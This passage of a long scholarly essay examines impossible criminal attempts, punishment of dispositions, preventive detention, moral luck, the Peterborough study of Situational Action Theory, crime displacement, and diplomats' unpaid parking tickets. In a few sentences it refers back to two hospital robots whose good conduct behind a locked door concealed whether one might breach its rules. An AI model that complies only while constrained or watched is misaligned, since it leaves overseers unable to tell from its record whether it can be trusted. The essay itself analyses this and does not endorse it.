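The Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform, had foreseen both the umbrella and the bargain cases. In 1980 it accepted that these people would be guilty in theory, but expected that nobody would prosecute them. Mrs Ryan's prosecution proved that expectation wrong, though Lord Bridge thought it would probably hold for other extreme cases.

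The central wording of the 1981 Act is still in force, although Parliament has changed the list of offences it covers. The Law Commission's *Conspiracy and Attempts* project produced a report and a draft Bill in December 2009. The government accepted the recommendations, but they will not become law.

### Shooting a man who may already be dead

American courts had long treated legal impossibility, but not factual impossibility, as a defence to a charge of attempt. A man who fired at the pillow where his enemy usually slept was guilty of attempted murder, even though the enemy was sleeping elsewhere that night. Hunters who shot a stuffed deer out of season were not guilty of an attempt, because shooting a stuffed deer is not a crime. But the distinction depends heavily on how the act is described. One could also say that the hunters tried to kill a live deer and failed because none was there,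 just as the gunman failed because the bed was empty.

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template that American states may adopt in whole or in part, largely abandons the distinction. Section 5.01 of the text, which the institute adopted in May 1962 and Open Casebook's *MPC 5.01 Criminal Attempt* reproduces, covers three situations. In the first, a person purposely does what would be a crime if the circumstances were as he believes. In the second, he does everything he thinks necessary to bring about a forbidden result. In the third, he takes a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime, again judged by the circumstances as he believes them to be. Shivpuri would fall under the first, since he had actually received and kept the packages.

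New York adopted a similar rule in 1967, and its highest court first applied it in *People v Dlugash* (1977). Melvin Dlugash told police that he had spent a night drinking with Michael Geller and Joe Bush. Geller pressed Bush for rent, and Bush shot him with a .38 pistol. Two to five minutes later, Dlugash fired about five shots into Geller's head and face with his own .25. He said that Geller already looked dead. The doctors could not say whether he was, because Bush's shots to the chest could have killed him very quickly or taken five to ten minutes.

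The jury convicted Dlugash of murdering Geller, but the prosecution had not proved beyond reasonable doubt that Geller was alive when Dlugash shot him. The New York Appellate Division dismissed the case, holding that no evidence contradicted Dlugash's claim that he thought Geller was dead. The Court of Appeals of New York agreed that the murder conviction could not stand, but held that Dlugash was guilty of attempted murder even if Geller had died minutes earlier. The judges pointed to the five close-range shots to the head, his help in disposing of the guns and the false story he first told. They reasoned that the jurors, by convicting him of murder, must have found that he meant to kill a living person. The Appellate Division then reduced the conviction to attempted murder in *People v. Dlugash* (1977).

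The rule is easier to accept than its application to Dlugash. The jurors found that he thought Geller was alive, but they did so as part of a murder verdict that also required Geller to be alive, which the evidence could not establish. Dlugash may also have hidden the guns only to protect himself or Bush. When an attempt is impossible, the outcome is little evidence of what the person believed, so the case may depend on inferences like these. Shivpuri's confession made his belief much easier to prove.

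Some states have added safeguards. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Criminal Attempt* (1972) counts conduct as a substantial step only if it strongly corroborates the criminal intent. Under a model jury instruction from the New Jersey Courts, jurors judge an impossible attempt by what a *reasonable* person would have believed the facts to be. This would probably protect someone who puts sugar in a rival's tea believing that sugar is a deadly poison. The English Act has no such requirement.

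### Where a failed crime falls on the way to a breach

In the corned-beef case, Lord Hailsham used the New Zealand judge Turner's list of the ways someone who sets out to commit a crime may end up not committing it. The table compares Hailsham's views in 1973 with the result under the 1981 Act, and divides Turner's last category into mistakes about facts and mistakes about law.

| What happens | What is missing | Lord Hailsham's view in 1973 | Under the 1981 Act |
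|---|---|---|---|
| A burglar gives up while still preparing | The choice to go through with it | No attempt | No attempt |
| An attacker stops just before completing the crime | The choice to finish | Attempt | Attempt |
| Police interrupt a burglar who is forcing a window | Opportunity | Usually an attempt | Attempt, if he is past preparation |
| The burglar's jemmy is too weak for the window | Capability | Attempt | Attempt |
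| A thief comes for a ring that is now at the bank | Opportunity | Generally no attempt | Attempt |
| A man deals in snuff, thinking it is heroin | A ban that covers the goods | No attempt | Attempt |
| A man imports snuff, thinking that snuff is illegal | A ban of any kind | No attempt | No attempt |

Judges have drawn the boundary between preparation and attempt surprisingly late. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a teacher found a man in the boys' lavatories of a school where he had no business being. His rucksack held a large kitchen knife, rope and masking tape. The Court of Appeal had little doubt about his intentions but quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had not yet approached any pupil. The Model Penal Code's "substantial step" test suggests an earlier boundary, since it focuses on what the person has already done instead of what remains. In England, once the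 judge decides that there is enough evidence of an attempt, whether the defendant went beyond preparation is a question of fact.

The last two rows differ only in the kind of mistake. Section 1(3) lets a court judge the defendant on the facts as the defendant believed them to be, but only under the actual law. According to the opinion in *Dlugash*, the Model Penal Code similarly requires that the result the person wants be a crime.

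*R v Taaffe*, which the House of Lords decided in 1984, is almost the reverse of Shivpuri's case. Taaffe drove into England with packages that he believed contained foreign currency, and he wrongly thought that importing currency was illegal. The packages actually contained cannabis. The judges held that he was not guilty of knowingly evading the ban on cannabis, because on the facts as he believed them he was doing nothing unlawful. He was as willing as Shivpuri to break what he took to be the law, and he did bring in drugs, but only Shivpuri was convicted, because the offence Taaffe thought he was committing did not exist.

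### Why a disposition alone is not a crime

The Model Penal Code was meant to judge would-be criminals by what was in their minds, because its drafters thought this a better guide to how dangerous someone is. If an attempt matters because it shows that someone is dangerous, waiting for one may seem arbitrary when other evidence shows the same disposition.

English judges had rejected that step long before. In 1855 Baron Parke held that "the mere intention to commit a misdemeanour is not criminal" and that some act is necessary, a passage that Lord Hailsham later quoted in the House of Lords. In the United States the question became a constitutional one in *Robinson v. California* (1962). A California statute made it an offence to "be addicted to the use of narcotics", punishable by at least 90 days in jail. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict Lawrence Robinson for being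 an addict even if they did not find that he had used drugs in the state. The Supreme Court struck the law down as cruel and unusual punishment. Justice Stewart's majority opinion compared addiction to an illness and left California free to punish the use, purchase or possession of drugs. Justice Harlan agreed with the result but treated addiction more like a disposition. He took it to be no more than a compelling propensity to use narcotics, so the jury could have punished Robinson for "a bare desire to commit a criminal act".

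*Powell v. Texas* (1968) limited *Robinson*. Leroy Powell, a chronic alcoholic, appealed against a fine for being drunk in public and argued that his condition left him no choice. The justices upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Marshall, writing for four of them, reasoned that Texas had punished Powell for being drunk in public on a particular occasion, not for being an alcoholic. Justice White cast the fifth vote on narrower grounds. He thought it might be wrong to punish an addict for giving in to an irresistible urge, but Powell had not shown that he could not stay off the streets that night. In *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024), the Supreme Court followed the narrow reading of *Robinson* when it allowed a city to punish homeless people for camping on public land. *Robinson* therefore still prevents a state from punishing someone merely for having a condition such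 as addiction, but gives him little protection if the condition leads him to a forbidden act.

There are reasons to require an act even apart from the American constitution. A person with a bad disposition may never get the opportunity to act on it, or may decline if he does. Punishing him beforehand would also remove one of his reasons to decline. And since many people have at some time wanted to do something illegal, a law against such desires would give officials a pretext to prosecute almost anyone they disliked.

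### Detaining people for what they might do

Governments nevertheless restrict people because of predicted danger, usually without calling it punishment. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Kansas could confine a man with a long history of sexually abusing children after he had served his sentence. The majority classed this as civil confinement, which required proof of a mental abnormality as well as danger. The dissenters thought that Kansas had undermined its claim that the confinement was civil by delaying his treatment until after the prison term. In England, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 created "imprisonment for public protection" for certain violent and sexual offenders. They served a minimum term and then stayed in prison until the Parole Board judged them safe to release. Parliament abolished the sentence for new cases in 2012 but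 did not release those already serving it.

Supporters of such measures can point to quarantine. Ferdinand Schoeman argued in *On Incapacitating the Dangerous* (1979) that if a state may confine the carrier of a deadly disease, who has done nothing wrong, it is hard to see why it may never confine a dangerous person on similar terms. Potential victims have rights too, and they should not have to wait for an injury before the state protects them. One reply is that a predicted attack, unlike the spread of a virus, depends on what the person chooses to do, so confining him now assumes that he will choose badly.

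The other main objection is about error, and it gets stronger as the predicted act gets rarer. In a constructed example, 50 of 1,000 prisoners due for release would go on to commit a serious attack. An assessment correctly flags 80% of those 50, which is 40 people, and wrongly flags 20% of the other 950, which is 190. If the state detains everyone flagged, about 83% of the detainees would have attacked nobody. If it releases everyone, 50 attackers will be at large instead of 10. Better statistics can't settle how to weigh those 40 attackers against the 190 people wrongly held, because that depends on how serious the attacks are and how long the detention lasts.

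Detention also makes its own mistakes hard to detect. A harmless prisoner and a dangerous one may both behave well behind a locked door, as the two hospital robots did, so the record gives the authorities little reason to reconsider. Some preventive orders avoid much of this by restricting one opportunity instead of a whole life, such as by barring a violent man from his former partner's street. His conduct can still show whether he respects the order, and if he breaches it, he has actually committed an offence.

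### Luck, and punishing failure less

Shivpuri would have acted no differently if his packages had contained heroin. We ordinarily think people are to blame only for what they control, yet we judge them partly by things they don't. Thomas Nagel called this moral luck in an essay of that name, published in 1976 and revised for his book *Mortal Questions* (1979). The more familiar kind is luck in *results*, as when a would-be murderer's guilt seems to depend on whether a bird flies into the path of his bullet. Luck in *circumstances* concerns the tests people face. Nagel's example is a concentration camp officer who might have led a quiet and harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. Nagel compares him with a man who lived harmlessly in Argentina but might have become such an officer if he had not left Germany in 1930.

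The law is divided on whether luck in results should affect punishment. Under section 4 of the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, an attempt generally carries the same maximum penalty as the completed crime. But a life sentence is compulsory for murder and only the maximum for attempted murder, so a judge can give a much shorter sentence to a gunman who misses. The Model Penal Code grades attempts the same as the completed offence, except for the gravest crimes.

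In "The Punishment that Leaves Something to Chance" (1989), David Lewis tried to make sense of the lighter penalty for failed attempts. He imagined courts that openly punished by lottery. Everyone who tried to kill would draw lots, with the same chance of a severe sentence as his victim had of dying. If a shot had a 60% chance of killing, the gunman would face a 60% chance of the severe sentence, whether he hit or missed. Two gunmen who took the same shot would face the same risk, and in that sense would be treated the same, even if only one of them drew the severe sentence.

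Lewis then imagined the court making the draw by re-enacting the shooting as exactly as possible and giving the severe sentence if the dummy victim "died". No re-enactment could be more exact than the original shooting, so the court might as well use that. This produces the familiar practice, in which the gunman who kills gets the severe sentence and the gunman who misses gets the lighter one. Lewis concluded that the practice amounts to a disguised penal lottery. He did not claim to have proved that such lotteries are just. But anyone who thinks the practice is fair to both gunmen could defend it as a lottery, and anyone who finds a lottery outrageous has a reason to object to the practice.

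Impossible attempts are hard to fit into Lewis's lottery analogy. Shivpuri's plan had no chance of succeeding given what was in the suitcase, so a lottery with the same odds would never give him the severe sentence, although the chance may have been quite high given what he knew when he accepted the suitcase. Lewis's account can treat him like a courier whose suitcase held heroin only if the draw includes what Desai's people packed, and it is not obvious why a court should start the lottery at that point.

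Those who would punish successful and failed attempts alike say that equal risk is a poor substitute for equal punishment, because two equally guilty people still receive very different sentences. Sanford Kadish, in *The Criminal Law and the Luck of the Draw* (1994), found no rational justification for letting the harm that happens to follow determine the penalty. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan go further in *Crime and Culpability* (2009). They argue that someone is culpable once he unleashes a risk he can no longer control, and that the result adds nothing to his culpability. They would not punish a man who has aimed a loaded gun but can still lower it, since he may yet change his mind.

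A practical objection is that equal penalties leave a gunman who has missed with less to lose by firing again. The usual reply is that the second shot can be a further crime with its own penalty, and that a court can show leniency to someone who stops. A more philosophical objection is that the death matters, and that a killer has more to answer for than someone who missed. Michael Zimmerman accepts part of this in *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002). He says the killer is responsible for more things, including a death, but is not responsible to a greater degree than the man who missed.

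Zimmerman applies the same reasoning to luck in circumstances, where it is much harder to accept. Suppose another traveller would have taken Desai's £1,000 as readily as Shivpuri did, but Desai never spoke to him. On Zimmerman's view the two men are equally to blame, even though the second man is not to blame *for* anything. People who want failed attempts punished as severely as successful ones can reject this conclusion by holding that blame requires a choice, which the second man never made. A court could not punish him even if Zimmerman were right, because its only evidence would be a guess about what he would have said.

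## Peterborough teenagers: how personal tendency and place combine in rule-breaking

Nobody can show what the traveller Desai never met would have said to him, but criminologists who study many people can find out how often those with a given attitude break rules in a given kind of place. Per-Olof Wikström, a criminologist at Cambridge, and his colleagues designed the Peterborough Adolescent and Young Adult Development Study to do this. They have followed 716 randomly selected boys and girls from the English city of Peterborough who turned 12 in 2003.

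Wikström, Mann and Hardie (2018), in *Young people's differential vulnerability to criminogenic exposure*, analysed what these teenagers reported between ages 13 and 17. Personal tendency and place both helped predict whether a teenager would commit a crime in a given hour, but tendency was the stronger predictor. The same kind of place added many more crimes among teenagers with a strong tendency to offend than among the others.

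### Rules, options and settings

The analysis tested Situational Action Theory, which Wikström first proposed in 2004. He defines a crime as a breach of a rule of conduct stated in law. In *Explaining Criminal Careers As Crime Events* (2025), he argues that criminologists should explain why people break rules, not why they commit particular acts, since violence is legal in some circumstances and politicians can make a lawful act a crime overnight. He thinks the same process leads one person to cheat on a partner and another to shoot a member of a rival gang, though the content of that process differs greatly.

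Wikström sums up the theory as

P × E → A.

*P* is a person's crime propensity, the tendency to see crime as an option and choose it. It depends on her morals and her self-control. Her morals are the rules she has made her own and the guilt and shame that support them, and self-control is her ability to keep to those rules under pressure. *E* is her exposure to settings where the norms and their enforcement encourage crime or fail to discourage it. *A* is the resulting act. The arrow stands for a process of perceiving options and choosing between them, and the multiplication sign for the claim that the effect of propensity depends on exposure and vice versa.

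Propensity in this sense is broader than disregard. A girl who believes that shoplifting is very wrong but gives in whenever her friends dare her could get the same score as a boy who rarely acts on impulse but gives the rule no weight because he sees nothing wrong with shoplifting.

Wikström also uses the word "situation" in an unusual sense, to mean the options that a particular person perceives in a setting when something tempts or provokes her. Suppose two teenagers miss the last bus and notice an unlocked bicycle. One wonders whether to walk or ring her father, while the other wonders whether to walk or take the bicycle. They are in different situations even though the setting is the same. In Wikström's view, people choose among the options that occur to them, but they do not choose which options occur to them.

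Self-control and deterrence matter only when someone sees crime as one of several options and has to choose. They play no part if crime never occurs to her, or if she offends out of habit without deliberating. Self-control matters most when the setting encourages a crime she believes is wrong, and deterrence matters most when she sees nothing wrong with a crime that the setting forbids.

This adds a step between disregarding a rule and breaking it. An agent has to recognise the forbidden act as an option before it can compare that act with the best permitted one. A boy who does not care about property law may walk past the bicycle every evening because he has never thought of taking it.

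### Measuring people, places and hours

*Social Disadvantage and Crime* (Wikström and Treiber, 2016) describes the questionnaire that researchers gave the teenagers each year. The teenagers rated 16 acts, ranging from teasing a classmate to breaking into a building to steal, on a scale from "very wrong" to "not at all wrong". They also agreed or disagreed with eight statements about self-control, such as "I lose my temper pretty easily". The researchers combined the two scores to measure each teenager's propensity.

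To measure exposure, interviewers went hour by hour through four recent days (a Friday, a Saturday and two weekdays) with each teenager. They recorded the teenager's location, companions and activity, and any crime he committed. Criminologists call this record a space–time budget. It placed each hour in one of 518 areas with about 300 residents each, whereas earlier studies had typically used neighbourhoods of several thousand people.

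Information about the areas came from a 2005 postal survey, which asked adults how well their neighbours got on and how likely those neighbours were to step in if young people broke rules. Sociologists call this combination collective efficacy. About half of those approached replied, which gave 6,615 responses, or roughly 13 per area.

Wikström and colleagues counted an hour as exposed only if it met two conditions. The teenager had to be with peers, with no adult in charge and no organised activity, and had to be in the city centre, a local centre or one of the 25% of areas with the poorest collective efficacy. The diaries covered 190,508 waking hours, and the teenagers reported a crime in 125 of them, about one in 1,500.

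### What predicted a crime

The researchers trained an artificial neural network, a flexible statistical model, to estimate the probability of a crime in any given hour. They fitted it to half of the data, tested it on the other half and repeated this ten times with different halves. The model's score was how often it gave a higher probability to a random hour with a crime than to a random hour without one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The researchers first accounted for crimes that continued from the hour before, as 10 of the 125 did, then added predictors one at a time, each time choosing the one that gave the best score.

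Propensity came first and accounted for most of the model's predictive power. The absence of adult supervision came next and improved the score substantially. The presence of peers, being in a local or city centre, having nothing organised to do and poor collective efficacy made little further difference. Adding the day of the week and the time of day made the predictions worse, which suggests that the other measures had already captured the relevant differences between, for example, a Saturday night and a Tuesday morning.

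Wikström and colleagues take these results as support for their combined measure of exposure. But because the score levelled off, the results give little reason to think that an area's norms matter once we know whether an adult was present. The norms might still be a cause, since the elements of exposure tend to occur together and a model that already includes one can do without another.

In a simpler network that used only propensity and whether the hour was exposed, the probability of a crime rose steeply with propensity and was higher in exposed hours. The difference between exposed and unexposed hours was large for teenagers with a high propensity, but too small to be statistically significant for those whose propensity was more than 1.5 standard deviations below average.

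The probability of a crime in exposed hours was a roughly constant multiple of the probability in unexposed hours, so "more vulnerable" can mean two things. In an invented example, a girl with a low propensity commits a crime in 1 of every 10,000 unexposed hours, and a boy with a high propensity does so in 10. If exposure doubles both rates, it adds one crime per 10,000 hours for the girl and ten for the boy. The boy is more vulnerable if we count extra crimes, as Wikström and colleagues do, but the two are equally vulnerable if we compare how many times their risk multiplied. The same distinction applies to the hospital robot's chance of a breach on a single trip, which was also a product.

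Finally, the researchers used the model to estimate what would happen if everybody's propensity or everybody's exposure fell by one standard deviation.

| Simulated change | Crimes per 1,000 waking hours | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | |
| Lower propensity | 0.23 | 63% |
| Lower exposure | 0.53 | 15% |

The table does not show that changing people is four times as effective as changing places. A city might find it much easier to change exposure by one standard deviation than to change morals by one. The measure of exposure was also strict. It counted an hour with friends and no adult in a close-knit area as unexposed, so the simulation left many risky hours unchanged. And both figures come from comparing different teenagers and hours, not from changing either people or places. Wikström and colleagues say that their findings do not show which policies would work.

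### What a clean record was worth

The teenagers also reported how often they had committed any of nine kinds of crime in each calendar year, including shoplifting, assault, vandalism and burglary. Wikström and Treiber divided about 650 of them into five equal groups by propensity, and again by exposure.

| Group | Reported a crime, by propensity | Share of all crimes | Reported a crime, by exposure | Share of all crimes |
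|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 95% | 64% | 98% | 69% |
| Second | 90% | 21% | 92% | 17% |
| Middle | 77% | 9% | 73% | 8% |
| Fourth | 58% | 4% | 56% | 4% |
| Lowest fifth | 31% | 1% | 31% | 1% |

Exposure looks as important as propensity here, which seems to contradict the simulation. This is likely because Wikström and Treiber's measure of exposure also included how often a teenager's friends broke rules. Teenagers choose their friends, often because they have similar attitudes, so the measure probably partly reflects propensity.

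In the study, 194 of the 651 teenagers with a propensity score reported no crime over the five years, and only seven of these were in the highest fifth for propensity. A clean record therefore lowered the chance that a teenager belonged to that fifth from 20% to about 4%. Reporting at least one crime raised it only to 27%, because 457 teenagers had done so, including 40 from the lowest fifth.

This is the reverse of the hospital, where a breach ruled out the respectful robot and a clean record could mean very little. Over five years, most teenagers had plenty of chances to hit somebody or take something, so it was unusual to commit no offence at all. A single offence was too common to be revealing, but the number of offences was much more informative. Offenders in the highest fifth reported an average of 73 crimes each, and those in the lowest fifth reported four. Nearly half of all the crimes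 were reported by 27 teenagers, 4% of the sample.

An hourly diary with no crime in it was much weaker evidence. The 716 participants reported only 125 crime hours, so at least 82% of them had diaries without a crime. Yet 70% of the teenagers admitted to a crime when asked about whole years. Most of those who broke the law therefore did not do so on the days the diaries covered.

The seven teenagers with a high propensity and no reported crimes are the study's closest examples of people who disregard rules without breaking them. According to the theory, they should have spent few hours in risky settings or met few temptations there. But a propensity score is only an estimate, and some of the seven may have respected the law more than they admitted or committed crimes they didn't report.

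A teenager's background was a poor substitute for measuring propensity or exposure. Of the 27 most persistent offenders, 19 came from disadvantaged backgrounds, but 93% of the teenagers from such backgrounds did not become persistent offenders. Family and neighbourhood disadvantage at age 12 accounted for about 4% of the variation in how much crime the teenagers reported, while propensity and exposure together accounted for about 56%.

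### Limits of the diaries and questionnaires

Almost everything the researchers knew about a teenager's morals, movements and crimes came from the teenager. Someone who hides his thefts may also claim to think theft very wrong, and someone who likes to shock an interviewer may exaggerate both his crimes and his indifference. Either habit would make propensity look like a better predictor than it is. The interviewers also asked about morals after the diary days, so a boy who had stolen something might have since decided that stealing was not so bad. Wikström and colleagues think propensity is unlikely to change much in a few days, and the scores were fairly stable, with correlations of about 0.7 from one year to the next.

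The teenagers were also not assigned to places at random. Some may have gone into town without adults because they planned to shoplift, in which case the setting was part of the plan rather than its cause. Keeping those teenagers at home might have prevented the theft or merely postponed it, and the diaries cannot show which.

The diaries also don't record whether an exposed hour offered an opportunity for crime. The surroundings in such an hour do little to discourage crime, but there may be nothing to steal and no one to fight. When a teenager did nothing wrong in an exposed hour, the diaries don't show whether the teenager considered a crime and decided against it or never thought of one. To approach this question separately, the Peterborough researchers gave participants imaginary scenarios in which provocation and supervision varied at random. Participants with a high propensity more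 often chose a violent response, especially when the provocation was mild. This supports the theory, though what people say they would do may differ from what they do.

The small number of crimes is another reason for caution, because a few persistent offenders could account for many of the 125 crime hours. If hours from the same teenager fell into both halves of the data, the network may partly have learned to identify those teenagers by their scores. In 2025 Wikström wrote that he knew of no longitudinal study that had effectively matched propensity and exposure to the exact moments when people committed crimes.

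### Tests in other countries

*What next for tests of the situational model of Situational Action Theory?* (Hardie and Rose, 2025) reviewed 37 studies published between 2016 and 2020. Fifteen tested whether exposure matters more for people with a higher propensity, and 13 of these fully supported the theory. A study in Bangladesh found no such interaction. Another, in Russia and Ukraine, found that a neighbourhood's moral climate had more influence on people with a *lower* propensity. Beth Hardie also co-wrote the 2018 Peterborough paper, so the review is not by outsiders, but it is quite critical of how researchers have tested the theory.

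Hardie and Rose's main complaint is that most studies don't establish whether the person was in the relevant place when the crime happened. A questionnaire may show that teenagers who both care little about rules and spend many evenings in town commit the most crimes, but not that those crimes happen in town. Only four of the studies used hourly diaries of real life. Many relied on loose substitutes, such as cynicism about the law for personal morals or a best friend's attitudes for the norms of a setting. The usual self-control questions come from a rival theory that treats self-control as a fixed trait. For Wikström, self-control is the ability to keep to one's own morals, and this ability can vary with the situation.

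The results also differed greatly by statistical method. The 37 studies contained 51 tests of various interactions derived from the theory. Two of the 12 tests that relied only on non-linear models gave full support, compared with 33 of the other 39. Hardie and Rose cite evidence that non-linear models often miss interactions that exist.

Part of the disagreement may instead be about what counts as an interaction. A linear model tests whether exposure adds more crimes for one person than for another, while some non-linear models, such as negative binomial regression, test whether it multiplies the risk by more. For the invented boy and girl above, whose risks both double, a linear model would find an interaction and a negative binomial model would not. If P × E is literally a product, one should expect the negative result. Researchers would need to say which kind of interaction they mean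 before a test could count against the theory.

In a later study, *Crime propensity and lifestyle risk*, Hirtenlehner and Mesko (2025) surveyed adolescents in Slovenia and used a risky lifestyle as a stand-in for exposure to risky settings. As the theory predicts, a risky lifestyle was more strongly associated with crime among adolescents with a higher propensity for it. Self-control protected adolescents from the effects of a risky lifestyle mainly when their morals were weak. This seems to conflict with Wikström's definition of self-control as the ability to keep to one's own morals, since people with weak morals have less to keep to. A possible explanation is that adolescents with strong morals hardly ever saw crime as an option, so they had little use for self-control.

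Xun, Roman and colleagues, in *Morality–Environment Interactions and Youth Crime*, compared adolescents aged 14 to 16 in the UK and China. Among 716 British participants, weak morals and high exposure each predicted more offending, and the combination increased it further. Among 588 Chinese participants, the effects were weaker and less consistent. The British sample is the same size as the Peterborough cohort, so it may well be the same group rather than a new test. It is still uncertain how far the Peterborough pattern holds outside Europe.

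### Targets and guardians

Another school of criminology leaves out the offender's attitude. Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson, in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979), assumed that some people are inclined to commit crimes and asked when they get the chance. Their routine activity theory holds that a crime such as theft or assault happens only when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. A capable guardian is anyone whose presence would discourage the crime.

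They wanted to explain why crime in the United States had risen sharply in the 1960s even though many conditions people blamed for crime, such as poverty, had improved. They argued that daily life had changed. More women went out to work and more people lived alone, so more homes stood empty during the day. Goods had also become easier to carry off. The lightest television in one retailer's catalogue weighed 38 pounds in 1960 and 15 pounds in 1970. On this account, burglary could rise steeply without anyone caring less about the law.

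The Peterborough results fit routine activity theory in one respect, because the absence of an adult was the element of exposure that clearly improved prediction, and an adult who might step in is what Cohen and Felson meant by a guardian. But the theory does not explain why most unsupervised hours passed without a crime, or why a fifth of the teenagers committed nearly two-thirds of the offences. Wikström and colleagues object that such theories assume people mainly follow their self-interest, and that the theories do not explain how a person's character and a setting interact.

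The objection is fair if the aim is to predict which teenager will steal, but Cohen and Felson were explaining changes in a whole country's crime rate. Holding attitudes constant is reasonable if they stay roughly the same while opportunities multiply. However, the theory provides no way to check this assumption, because a rise in the number of willing offenders would also produce more burglaries.

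### Whether blocked offences move elsewhere

When blocking one crime sends offenders to another place or target, criminologists call it displacement. West Germany accidentally tested for this in 1980, when it introduced on-the-spot fines for riding a motorcycle without a helmet. People who stole motorcycles on impulse rarely had a helmet with them, so the police could now spot them easily. *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (1989), by Pat Mayhew, Ronald Clarke and David Elliott, reports that motorcycle thefts fell from about 153,000 in 1980 to about 54,000 in 1986. Car thefts rose over the same period, but only from about 64,000 to 70,000.

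Most of the thieves apparently wanted a motorcycle that was easy to take, and when the helmet law made that harder, they did not think a car was worth the trouble. They complied with the law on theft but still disregarded it, because the helmet law had not given them any more respect for other people's property.

Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers looked for displacement more widely in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), using 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder or riskier. The evaluations gave them 574 observations of what happened to other places, times, targets or types of crime. They found displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27% they found the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also fell where nobody had taken any measures. In the 13 studies that allowed an overall estimate, the amount of crime that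 moved to nearby areas was generally less than the amount the measures had prevented.

Displacement may have gone undetected in the remaining cases, since an evaluator who watches only the neighbouring streets will miss a burglar who takes up fraud, and small studies may not detect a modest shift. Still, later reviews support the same conclusion. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (2019), by Anthony Braga and colleagues, reviewed 65 studies of extra policing in high-crime places and found that crime in nearby areas was more likely to fall too than to rise.

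*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), by Christopher Blattman and colleagues, reported less encouraging results from a very large experiment in Bogotá. The city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of more police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. Crime fell only modestly on the treated streets, and property crime seemed to move to streets nearby. There were inconclusive signs that murders and rapes fell across the city. Wikström's distinction between temptation and provocation suggests a possible reason for this difference between property and violent crime. A thief who wants money can look for it on another street, but a man who wants to hit the person who just insulted him has no reason to look for another victim.

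## Diplomats' parking in New York before and after enforcement

The Peterborough researchers estimated each teenager's propensity partly by asking about morals, but Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, estimated it from conduct alone. They counted the parking tickets that United Nations diplomats in New York left unpaid during years when the city had no way to punish them.

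Diplomatic immunity protects UN diplomats and their families from prosecution and lawsuits in the United States, but it does not exempt them from the parking rules. The police ticketed diplomats' cars, but until late 2002 nothing happened to a diplomat who ignored the ticket. About 1,700 diplomats were in the city at the start of the study. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats ran up over 150,000 unpaid tickets and more than $18 million in fines. Of the violations, 43% were for parking in loading zones, typically blocking a driveway or business entrance, and 7% were for parking at fire hydrants.

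The setting suits the question well. Some 87% of the missions were within a mile of the UN complex, so their staff looked for parking in the same crowded streets. The police also kept writing tickets, so there was a record of violations even though they went unpunished.

The table gives unpaid tickets per diplomat per year for some of the 149 countries, before and after the city gained a penalty it could enforce. The corruption index combines other indices, most of them based on surveys of experts and investors. Its average is about zero, and higher scores mean more corruption.

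| Country | Diplomats in 1998 | Corruption index | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 9 | −1.07 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 24 | 0.25 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Chad | 2 | 0.84 | 125.9 | 0.00 |
| Nigeria | 25 | 1.01 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 16 | −1.00 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Colombia | 16 | 0.61 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Norway | 12 | −2.35 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

### Becker's parking space

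The standard economic theory of crime also began with a decision about parking in New York. In *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), his Nobel lecture, Gary Becker recalled driving to Columbia University in the 1960s to examine a student. He was late, so he weighed the price of a parking lot against the likelihood and size of a fine. He decided to park illegally on the street and did not get a ticket.

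Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects more utility from it than from the other uses of his time and resources. His expected utility from the offence is

*EU* = *pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*),

where *Y* is what he gains from the offence, *p* is the probability of conviction and *f* is the punishment expressed in money. Almost every fine in the New York data was $55. If an ordinary driver expects a ticket one time in four, parking illegally costs him $13.75 on average, which beats a garage at $20 unless he dislikes the risk. (The odds and the garage price are invented.) For a diplomat *f* was zero, so the expected utility was simply *U*(*Y*), however often the police wrote tickets.

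Fisman and Miguel take models like Becker's to predict high rates of illegal parking among *all* diplomats when there is no enforcement, so Norway's clean record is a surprise. That prediction follows if people differ only in the incentives they face. But in Becker's full equation, the number of offences depends on the probability of conviction (*p*), the punishment (*f*) and a third term, *u*, which covers everything else, including a person's "willingness to commit an illegal act". In his Nobel lecture, Becker said that moral considerations kept many people from committing crimes even when the crimes were profitable and would go undetected.

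The Norwegians' behaviour is therefore consistent with Becker's theory, but not with a version that leaves out *u*. This third term plays much the same role as the weight *w* that an agent puts on a rule. Its drawback is that one can explain almost any difference between people after the fact by assuming that they differ in *u*. Becker's theory predicts that a diplomat will park illegally less often if the penalty rises, but one can't predict how often he will do so when the penalty is zero without already knowing his *u*.

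### Corruption at home and tickets abroad

Fisman and Miguel tested whether corruption in the diplomats' home countries predicted that difference. They interpret a diplomat's conduct without penalties as showing an "underlying propensity to break rules for private gain". They used a negative binomial regression, a model for counts that vary more than chance alone would produce, and accounted for the size of each mission.

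The coefficient on the corruption index was 0.48, with a standard error of 0.18. Nigeria and Norway are 3.36 points apart on the index, and

*e*^(−0.48 × 3.36) ≈ 0.20,

so the model predicts about 80% fewer unpaid tickets for a mission with Norway's score than for one of the same size with Nigeria's.

Controlling for national income did not weaken the relationship, which suggests that it did not arise because diplomats from poor countries were unable to afford a garage. Controlling for region or for government salaries relative to average income did not weaken it either. The relationship was similar for tickets issued between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. more than five blocks from the UN, when few diplomats would have been working. It also held for blocked hydrants and for double-parking on narrow streets, so it did not depend on trivial offences such as expired meters. An earlier version of the study,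 *Cultures of Corruption* (2006), found a similar relationship among embassy diplomats in London.

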